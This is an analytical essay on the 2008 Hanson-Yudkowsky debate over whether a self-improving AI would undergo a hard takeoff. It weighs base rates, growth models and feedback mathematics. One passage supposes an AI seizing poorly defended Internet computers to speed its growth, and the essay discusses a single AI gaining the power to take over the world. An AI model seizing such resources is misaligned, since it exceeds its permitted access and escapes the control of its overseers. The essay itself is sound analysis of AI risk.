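# Robin Hanson's "Beware Hockey Stick Plans" and the case against forecasting a hard AI takeoff

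## The hard-takeoff claim Hanson was answering

"Beware Hockey Stick Plans" is a short blog post that the American economist Robin Hanson published on 4 December 2008. In it, Hanson compares a forecast by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the sales projections in start-ups' business plans, which stay nearly flat for a while and then turn sharply upward. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself would probably go from modest abilities to far beyond everything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. Writers on AI call this a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky called it "FOOM".

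Hanson and Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange along with their comments on each other's posts. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the book's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson taught economics but had also worked in computing. His George Mason University staff page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In the debate he relied mostly on the economics of growth, arguing that hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking its concepts against data. Yudkowsky used concepts he had largely developed himself, because he thought a self-improving AI would be too unlike anything in the economists' data.

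In a post of 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI written by programmers would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

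Earlier in 2008, Hanson had written that the next jump in growth would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. He doubted that one project could keep such a jump to itself. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position as a gradual AI revolution, like those of farming and industry, with many inventors each building on the last. That description is right about how widely he expected the gains to spread, but misleading about speed.

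### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the argument on 12 November with *Fund UberTool?*, a story about investment. He points out that people use some tools to improve others, and that this can happen in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C, and C aiding A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set of tools can improve very quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die out, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

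He then asks the reader to play a venture capitalist. A company named UberTool has picked a promising set of tools and wants millions to push them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements in-house until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, and so more or less take over the world. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

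Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the firm would need an invention comparable to animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and preferably something well beyond farming. He said he would also distrust any UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, since people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

The next day Hanson offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart had proposed that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He ran a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson thought that if anyone had ever been at the start of an UberTool storm, it was Engelbart. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed,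 and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A closed group cuts itself off from those insights, and Hanson saw no reason why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would escape the same problem.

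Engelbart's example is only suggestive evidence. He never tried to pull ahead of the world in secret, and because his team ran out of money, its record is a poor test of how far its improvements could have compounded.

In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, posted on 26 November, Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed but gave a different reason. He argued that Engelbart's loop was weak because Engelbart could not redesign human brains or speed up progress in the outside world. Most of the work of thinking, in his view, happens in brain processes that people can't observe in themselves or change. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labor of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. Then a word processor that he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive, because coming up with good sentences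 and arguments would be as hard as before. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent boost to its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the labor of thinking, "would be a different story".

### An AI that works on itself

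The idea of such a mind predated Yudkowsky, as he told Hanson. The mathematician I. J. Good had reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* opens its discussion with the passage in which he used the term.

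The process is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves the methods by which it thinks, which also makes it better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that stores and retrieves its memories using some algorithm X. Finding a better algorithm than X is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI can install the answer in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. He kept the term for this narrow case and refused to apply it to humanity's invention of farming or science, which left the human brain unchanged. Forethought, a research group, defines the term far more loosely, to include periods when people still do almost all the work.

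The most obvious thing that could slow the process is diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Programmers run into this constantly. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that runs at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency, which can double its efficiency only twice before reaching the limit. The essay adds that the largest gains come early, from choosing the right general method, and that later work on details yields less and less.

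Yudkowsky set out why he expected the brake to fail in two posts, *Recursive Self-Improvement* on 1 December and Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) the day after. Both use a comparison with bonds. Take a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. In symbols, y = m·t, where y is the total received, t the number of years and m the yearly payment. A second owner uses every payment to buy more bonds, so the speed at which the holding grows depends on how large it already is:

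dy/dt = m·y

Here dy/dt is the rate of growth, and m is now an interest rate instead of a sum in dollars. Starting from one unit, the solution is y = e^(m·t), which is compound interest. If both owners start with $100 at 10 percent, after thirty years the first has collected $300 and still has the original $100. The second, with continuous compounding, has about $2,000.

Yudkowsky thought all of history so far resembled the first owner in one crucial respect. Evolution built brains, and brains built science and technology, but the technology did not rebuild the brains. An AI rewriting its own algorithms would complete the loop. He argued that when a chain of such processes feeds back into its own beginning, it should either peter out quickly or go FOOM.

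The bond equation alone does not show that a takeoff would be hard. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* later objected, correctly, that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish slow growth from fast. At 2 percent a year, for example, a reinvested bond takes about 35 years to double. Yudkowsky himself said he did not think equations like this could really describe a self-improving AI. He used the comparison to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

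The either-or comes from another of Yudkowsky's analogies, the nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is one half, the first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the series adds up to two improvements. If k stays above 1, each round is larger than the last. Yudkowsky gave two examples where k is below 1. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimize its own code and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little, used the improved rules to make a few more changes, and then stopped improving.

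For the second kind, Yudkowsky had only the physics, where speed depends on the length of each round as well as on k. At k = 1.0006, a figure he uses for a reactor, output doubles in roughly 1,150 rounds, which takes neutrons about a tenth of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month, the same k would give a doubling time of about 96 years. To rule out a moderate pace, he needs k to rise well above 1 or the rounds to be very short, and his case for both rests on history and on several sources of sudden gain.

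Yudkowsky's argument rested partly on history. Evolution applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans, and their brains improved at a steady or rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain is about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, whereas steeply diminishing returns might have required it to be a hundred times larger. Human brains then stayed much the same while technology grew exponentially or faster. Yudkowsky could see no reasonable way to combine those two curves in a feedback loop and get progress at a pace people would recognize. He did allow that intelligent design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. In *Hard Takeoff* he mocks this as a fairy tale, since the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, with bumps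 in exactly the right places, to produce a gentle slope. That is a fair objection to a curve chosen to produce a particular result. But the steep curve was also a guess, because nobody in 2008 had measured how hard it is for an AI to improve an AI.

Yudkowsky also described ways an AI could make sudden gains. One that was improving slowly could seize poorly defended computers on the Internet or rent a bigger cloud, and he guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve ten times as fast. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so a well-designed program might think much faster than a person. He expected the real FOOM to begin once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, because it could then take over the researchers' part of the loop.

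### The keyhole

Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this because there were so many possible jumps and bottlenecks. A reader who signed as Phil asked how anyone can say that a moderate takeoff is unlikely if no mathematics can predict the course of a takeoff.

Yudkowsky replied that these are separate problems, just as predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is a different task from estimating the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it must pass through to hit Earth. He had already used the word for the narrow range of conditions under which self-improvement would proceed at a speed people could follow. He said people mistake that range for the whole universe because it is all they have experienced, much as livable temperatures seem normal on Earth although most of the universe is far hotter or colder. His analysis therefore came down to the statement that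 "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole", meaning that it will be either so slow as to be stuck or so fast as to be FOOM. He suggested that the prediction was not so radical when seen this way.

Yudkowsky thinks only a small fraction of the ways AI growth might go are moderate, so the real one is probably not among them. Such a fraction is well defined for the asteroid Apophis, because astronomers have a law of gravity and a measured orbit with known errors. For AI, the fraction depends on how one counts the possibilities. Suppose, arbitrarily, that possible doubling times run from an hour to a million years, and that people can follow anything from a month to a century. If every growth rate in doublings per month is equally likely, the range people can follow is just over 0.1 percent of the possibilities, but if every tenfold change in doubling time is equally likely, it is about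 31 percent. *Hard Takeoff* doesn't establish which count is right.

Phil objected, more practically, that the AI would start out inside the keyhole. People would do all the work of improving it, possibly for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would for a time need people to build its parts. This is a reason to consider moderate growth more likely than its share of the abstract possibilities suggests, at least for the first year or decade.

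Hanson criticized the counting itself. He copied Yudkowsky's keyhole comment to the top of his 4 December post, then described an imaginary start-up that defends its sales forecast by sorting its models into slow and fast.

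## What the post argues, and how far base rates carry it

Hanson's imaginary start-up has analyzed many models of how demand for its product might grow, assuming only that demand never shrinks and never exceeds world output. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors would lose most of their million dollars if growth is slow, but would soon have billions in profit if it is fast. The start-up concludes that it is a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1 percent.

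Hanson was thinking of the dot-com boom, when business plans were notorious for curves like this. He quoted a 2005 magazine guide to pitching that told founders to estimate their market conservatively, because a ridiculous hockey-stick forecast would destroy whatever credibility they had built up.

The start-up's mathematics is fine. Growth compounds, so a model falls into one class or the other unless its growth rate stays very close to the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, sales that grow by 40 percent a year are worth about 5,600 times their starting level after thirty years, even after discounting. Sales that grow by 2 percent a year, discounted the same way, shrink to about two fifths of their starting level. But this only describes the models, and an investor also needs to know how often real products follow the fast ones.

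Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on the probability of the fast class. If that class pays $3 billion, a 0.1 percent chance of it is worth $3 million, three times the $1 million stake. A chance of one in 100,000 is worth only $30,000, so the investor would lose 97 percent of the stake on average. The break-even point is one chance in 3,000. The start-up offers 0.1 percent as a cautious guess, and it seems cautious next to a collection of models in which perhaps half are fast. But sorting the models supports 0.1 percent no more than it supports one in a billion.

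The parody is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky. His keyhole claim was only that AI would grow too slowly or too quickly for people to follow, which would be true even if every AI project stalled forever. The start-up in the parody also assigns a probability to fast growth. But Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was likely, so he needed a reason to favor fast growth over slow, and counting models could not provide one. His reasons came from evolution and brain size, which the parody doesn't address.

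### How rare explosions are

Hanson answers the start-up that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He adds that few nations or species grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long, and that the silence of the universe also suggests explosive growth is rare. This is an argument from base rates, or how often something has happened among comparable past cases. Forecasters call those cases the reference class.

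Start-ups are the class with the best data. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, and only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment. The start-up in the parody would have to return at least 1,000 times the investment. Even Google returned 320 times what Sequoia Capital had put in. Multiples of 1,000 do occur, but only for a very small number of start-ups, according to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which uses Carta's own records of venture funds. All these companies had already persuaded a professional investor, so the rate among business plans in general is presumably lower still.

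Professionals are also bad at telling which plans will work. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was 0.1, and companies that did extremely well had not scored statistically differently from companies that failed or did poorly. This supports Hanson's remark later in the post that new ventures rarely lack a coherent story to justify their hockey-stick forecasts, since every company in the sample had a story good enough to get money.

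Founders do not forecast well either. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked more than 6,000 American firms over five years to predict their next quarter's sales, and paid them for accuracy. Founders or chief executives gave about 94 percent of the answers. Only 18 percent of the forecasts came within 10 percent of actual sales, and on average they were 16 percent too optimistic. Among firms offered the largest reward, $400, the average bias fell by about three quarters, which suggests that some of the optimism is insincere. The firms were mostly small and the forecasts covered only three months, so the study is indirect evidence about a start-up promising billions. Investors seem to be aware of founders' optimism. UNSW's *How investors and entrepreneurs can play an accurate forecasting game* (2021) describes research in which investors judged over-optimistic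 entrepreneurs to be riskier, much as the pitching guide had warned.

Long odds can still be worth taking. In the American data, the best-performing 6 percent of start-ups produced about half of the gross return. *Private Equity Portfolio Companies* (2020), which covers over 45,000 buyout and venture investments, likewise attributes most of the value of venture funds to a few spectacular successes. Investors cope by holding many companies and paying in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. If one project in ten would pass an early test, and those that pass have a 10 percent chance of success, then investing after a pass is worth $890 on average. The test is therefore worth up to $89 to the investor.

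A low base rate is therefore a poor reason to ignore a possibility with very large stakes, and Hanson did not use it that way, since he agreed that some people should already be working on the risks of AI. But funding work in stages requires time to reconsider between them, and there would be none if an AI went from modest to overwhelming abilities over a weekend.

Nations are a weaker comparison. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with remarkably little change in pace. Over two centuries, output per person grew about 29-fold and the population about 34-fold, so total output grew roughly a thousandfold. That makes the United States one of Hanson's few exceptions, but its growth took two hundred years. Countries that grew faster, such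 as Japan, were mostly catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. This history is decent evidence that an economy full of inventors and investment need not produce runaway growth, but poor evidence about how fast an AI takeoff could be, because a country needs about twenty years to raise and train a worker, while a computer can copy a program in minutes.

Predators, disease and limited food keep most species' populations roughly level, but humans are an exception. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) estimates that about ten thousand people were alive two million years ago. There are now more than eight billion, around 800,000 times as many. One such case among millions of species is a very low base rate. But Yudkowsky's argument is about the intelligence of that one species, and he could fairly say that the right reference class is new kinds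 of mind. That class would have one member and one explosion, which is too little to calculate a rate from.

The silent universe is the hardest of Hanson's examples to use. If explosive growth were common, its effects might be visible in the sky, and astronomers have found none. But life or intelligence may be rare, in which case the silence is not evidence about what happens after a civilization builds AI. The silence also doesn't favor Hanson over Yudkowsky, because Hanson himself expected an economy that doubles within weeks, which would probably be about as likely to be visible from far away as a single runaway AI.

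None of these cases includes a product that takes over the work of its own designers. A start-up's product can sell very well without making the founders any smarter. So the base rates are a strong argument against the start-up, which offered only its models, but a much weaker one against someone with specific evidence about AI. They justify starting from a low probability of a hard takeoff, and how far to move from it depends on whether the feedback loop in AI research really is unusual.

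### Feedback in ordinary economies

Hanson thought "recursive" growth was not very unusual. He took the term to mean that, all else equal, one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, and he pointed out that standard growth theory has many cases of this. A larger population has more people to invent things. Cheaper transport joins regions into bigger markets, where many industries can produce on a larger scale. Tougher equipment lets people farm, mine and settle more kinds of places, and cheaper information storage lets firms study and reward more of what their workers do.

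In some of these loops, an improvement in one area leads to further improvement in the same area. In a comment under the post, Hanson explained that better transport allows a more specialized economy, including more specialized transport firms, which then improve transport further. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Underconstrained Abstractions*, another post in the debate, he wrote that the simplest standard model of this kind is "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice.

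Whether a loop produces acceleration depends on its strength. An equation that Roodman uses makes this easy to see. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, it is

growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, the growth rate stays constant, as with the compound interest on Yudkowsky's reinvested bond. If B is negative, growth slows, and if it is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BC, so every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. If the first doubling takes twenty years, the second takes less than fourteen, and output in the equation becomes infinite after about sixty-three years.

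Hanson gave two reasons, neither in the post itself, for thinking that most loops do not accelerate for long. In the comments, he said that people pick the low-hanging fruit first, which he called a "very fundamental" cause of diminishing returns. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that many processes grow much faster than the economy around them, but almost all slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. For example, a firm that doubles its sales every year will eventually run out of customers.

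These are good reasons to doubt any particular hockey-stick forecast, but they are weaker when applied to a whole economy. Roodman shows that if every input in a standard growth model responds to output, so that more output leads to more people, capital and technology, steady growth essentially never happens. Economists get steady growth from such models by assuming it. Growth can accelerate even as each new idea gets harder to find, because if doubling labor and capital doubles output, doubling technology as well more than doubles it.

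Roodman finds it harder to explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been nearly constant for two hundred years. One possible explanation is that the feedback loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. An economy that could turn output into more researchers by buying computers would restore the loop. This is a better reason for treating AI as special than the fact that its growth is recursive, and Hanson's examples do not refute it.

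### The three jumps

Hanson conceded that growth has accelerated over human history as a whole, and he called this the strongest evidence that acceleration can last. But he thought the acceleration had been concentrated in three sudden jumps, so he thought another jump was more likely than a smooth continuation of the curve.

The measurements come from his 1998 paper, which he revised in 2000. It uses 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most of the early ones are really population estimates, which the economic historian Brad De Long and Hanson turned into output on the grounds that consumption per person had long been roughly constant. Hanson fitted them with a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and put the earlier growth of animal brains in front for comparison. His preferred version gives these figures:

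| Growth mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The last row looks odd, because industry began long before 2020 and the world economy was doubling only about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the change from farming to industry was slow and still under way, and that 2020 was when the new part of the economy would overtake the old.

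Hanson forecast the next growth mode by applying each past speed-up to the industrial doubling time, which meant the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", and thought the change could come within a century.

The precision comes mostly from the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted the same history with a simple sum of four growth curves, and the average error was 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. That version puts the next doubling time anywhere between about eighteen days and four years. It also did better on Hanson's own test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold.

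A more serious criticism is that there may have been no distinct jumps. Roodman fits the whole period since 10,000 BC with a single accelerating curve plus random shocks, and on a suitable graph the farming and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations". Most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the range the model predicts. If growth followed a curve like that, Hanson would lose his reason for expecting a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in his reply to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which was that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

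The single curve also has problems. Roodman's version reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, which he takes as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But by the time Roodman wrote, population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman also admitted that his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a 10 percent chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. He accepted that growth might be best seen as episodic, but complained that Hanson had never systematically tested how well his proposed jumps fit the data.

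Garfinkel doubts that the data can settle the matter. He found premodern growth figures "extremely unreliable", and traced one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson agrees that the early data are poor. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he instead cited archaeological finds suggesting that complex tools and settled villages developed earlier and more gradually than scholars had believed. His model predicts a gradual change from hunting to farming, but so does a single accelerating curve, and the finds do not measure growth rates. Hanson's three jumps remain a reasonable reading of history, but they are much too uncertain to support a forecast given in weeks.

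Hanson also expected the next jump to be worldwide, because outsiders had been able to learn farming and industry from the people who already practiced them. Chimpanzees could not learn what early humans had learned, so those gains stayed with one species. He would expect a local jump only if the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees. His growth figures cannot be used to test this, because they record only the world's total output, which could look the same whether one country or company kept the gains to itself or everybody shared them.

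## Yudkowsky's replies and Hanson's answers, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the vast majority of AIs would not follow a hockey stick. He thought a good AI design was even harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But Microsoft and Google exist, he argued, so no law of diminishing returns stops every such forecast from coming true, even though many dot-com companies made silly ones. Hanson answered that he had never said nothing explodes, only that being able to find models with an explosion in them is little evidence of whether one will happen. Microsoft's success is consistent with that claim, since a low base rate allows for a few successes.

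Yudkowsky's admission about most AIs changes how the base rate applies, though. An investor loses money on every start-up that fails, whereas a hard takeoff needs only one AI project to succeed. If a thousand projects each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning a few days later, when he wrote that a faster AI would overtake any slow one. The calculation assumes that the projects fail for unrelated reasons. If improving an AI gets harder too quickly for all of them, having a thousand projects makes a takeoff no more likely than having one.

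Yudkowsky thought human economies run into diminishing returns largely because of poor incentives, unwieldy organizations, regulators and taxes, which would not plausibly trouble a single mind. He asked for an argument that returns diminish for a more fundamental reason. Hanson answered that people take the easiest gains first. This is a good answer because it doesn't depend on incentives. An AI working alone would also make the easy improvements first. Hanson's answer doesn't settle whether those improvements would make the AI good enough to find the hard ones just as quickly.

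### Engineers who run on their own chips

Hanson also asked for a precise definition of "recursion", because his examples from ordinary economies had feedback loops too. Yudkowsky said he meant a new loop in which the end of a chain of improvements feeds back into the design of something near its start, as when minds, rather than evolution, make minds. This did not satisfy Hanson, and the next day Yudkowsky tried again in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008).

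The post begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, he buys one $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and says he is now using the power of recursion. His total earnings grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, still linearly. Yudkowsky's test is to give him another $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens, the windfall makes no long-term difference. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income, which raises his later investments, and so on.

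Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He credited a reader named Tim Tyler with the claim that Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power roughly every eighteen months, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler commented that he had not said this, though he was happy to defend something similar. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the next doubling would take perhaps nineteen months with the 1998 computers and seventeen with the 2018 ones, and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

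Jed Harris, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, did so in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He thought the speed of progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed. Engineers find and fix them by simulating the physics, and better simulations let them cut their safety margins. Harris guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about manufacturing, which needs physical experiments, so he assumed no speed-up there. Manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so his estimate doesn't mean that Moore's Law would have run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on such simulations.

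The post's main example puts the engineers themselves on the chips. Suppose they are software copies of human minds, and that they need eighteen months of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months by the calendar, the third 4.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to thirty-six months. In symbols, let y be the thinking time so far and let chip speed be e^y. Then

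dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is the date when speed becomes infinite. If speed rises smoothly instead of in steps, that date comes after about twenty-six months.

Yudkowsky expected growth to run into physical limits, and said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". It also left out what interested him most, minds that are smarter and not just faster. He used it to show how much a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, so a stall in chip research that would otherwise last ten years would be over in about eight weeks.

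Harris's comment is a bigger problem for this example than either man noticed. If engineers think twice as fast and their computers also run twice as fast, they get no more simulation done per hour of thought than before. Suppose Moore's Law is exponential only because engineers who think at a constant speed keep getting faster computers. Once the engineers run on the chips, each hour of their thought adds a fixed amount to chip speed instead of a growing amount. But they also fit more hours of thought into each month, and the two effects cancel, so chip speed grows at the same exponential rate as before. Real chip research presumably lies somewhere between this extreme and the thirty-six-month explosion, but the history of Moore's Law doesn't show where.

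### What the exponent decides

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky switched between two meanings of "recursive". One was accelerating growth, and Hanson thought it an open question whether a self-improving AI would be recursive in that sense. The other was a loop in which several things help each other grow, which would include such an AI even if its growth didn't accelerate. Hanson also found the chip model extremely stark, because it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

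Yudkowsky replied that recursion is neither of these, but a change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), from a process that depends on time to one that depends on its own output. Hanson took this to mean adding one more power to the growth equation, and said nobody knew which sorts of AI would do that. Yudkowsky did not recognize his idea in that description, but it exactly fits his own example if the equation is written for chip speed, s. Ordinary Moore's Law is ds/dt = a·s, where a is a constant. When the engineers themselves run on the chips, it becomes ds/dt = a·s².

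Both are cases of a more general equation, leaving out the constant:

dy/dt = y^p

The exponent p measures how strongly the present level of y speeds up its further growth. Starting from y = 1, it has these effects:

| p | How long each doubling takes | When y becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer than the last | Never |
| 1 | The same as the last | Never |
| 1.1 | 7 percent less than the last | After 10 units of time |
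| 2 | Half as long as the last | After 1 unit of time |

Growth explodes only if p is above 1, and at exactly 1 it is exponential. The last row of the table covers the engineers who run on their own chips, whose successive doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Roodman's equation for the world economy has the same form, with p equal to 1 + B, so his estimate of 0.55 for B gives a p of 1.55.

Every row has a feedback loop, since even when p is 0.5, a larger y adds to itself faster than a smaller one. So Hanson was right that pointing out one or more feedback loops does not show that growth will accelerate. Yudkowsky partly agreed, telling Hanson that a recursive process can get stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded.

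He was wrong to add that when returns are sublinear, meaning that doubling the input less than doubles the output, the recursive version will be slower than the original. For example, F(t) = √t reaches 10 after 100 units of time. The recursive version, dy/dt = √y, follows y = t²/4 if it starts just above zero, and reaches 2,500 in the same time. It is behind only until about t = 2.5. Feedback can therefore greatly speed up a process without making it explode, a possibility that "flatline or FOOM" leaves out.

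On 7 December Hanson explained why he found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors usually develop together, with several feedback loops among them, and the total still grows exponentially apart from rare jumps. If someone models only two factors that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, the equations can easily go to infinity. A real FOOM would need a loop much stronger than all the effects working against it. Yudkowsky's examples of bonds and chips don't measure how strong that loop is in AI research.

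### The antiprediction

Yudkowsky returned to timescales on 9 December with what he called an antiprediction, a forecast that sounds bold only because people focus too much on a small part of the possibilities. His example is a man who tells a reporter he has a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery, because either he wins or he doesn't. The man may think "You won't win" needs proof, but it follows from counting the tickets. Hanson could have used the same example against the imaginary start-up.

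Yudkowsky applied the idea to an AI running on processors that take two billion steps a second. At that speed, 10^15 sequential steps take about six days and 10^19 take 158 years. He thought an AI that went FOOM would probably need fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19, because the range between them is fairly narrow. On a scale of powers of ten from the Planck time, a tiny unit derived from physical constants, to the age of the universe, that range covers four of about 61 powers, or 7 percent.

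Most of that scale has nothing to do with computers. These processors take half a nanosecond per step, which rules out the first 34 powers of ten and raises the share to 15 percent. If a takeoff could last anywhere from an hour to a thousand years, the share is 58 percent. As with the keyhole, the answer depends on how one counts. Yudkowsky himself called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

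Two days later, in a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require a takeoff within a week. One that took two years, or about 10^17 steps, would "still carry the weight of the argument". Two years falls within the range he had just called a narrow target. The weakness of the antiprediction therefore does little damage to his wider case, but the antiprediction can't support that case either.

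### Sixty doublings

Hanson had grown impatient by 10 December, when he wrote in a post titled *What Core Argument?* that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but "there's just not much there". As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected one AI to grow from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson put this growth at over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which is one doubling every 2.8 hours. (Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings.) He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and reasoned that the world's population accounts for about ten orders of magnitude and the AI would presumably start far below one person. He argued that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would predict such growth, and that the usual historical comparisons didn't suggest it either.

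Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected that it would take some number of years of work to bring an AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build nanotechnology (machinery made to atomic precision), and would grow further after that.

With this correction, Yudkowsky's and Hanson's figures for the speed of growth are close, though they were not measuring quite the same thing. Two to six orders of magnitude is seven to twenty doublings. Spread over the two years that Yudkowsky was willing to accept, each doubling would take between five weeks and nearly four months. Hanson expected a future economy that doubled once a week to once a month. The two men would still disagree about whether one project could keep the gains.

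The correction also weakens one of Hanson's calculations. On 7 December he had imagined a series of twenty deep insights into AI, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would improve the system a millionfold, which he called nowhere near enough. By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI would need at most a millionfold improvement to get from the critical point to nanotechnology. Hanson's stronger objection was that he saw no evidence for such a series. In his experience, AI researchers mostly rearranged a few old designs, and their systems had too little knowledge.

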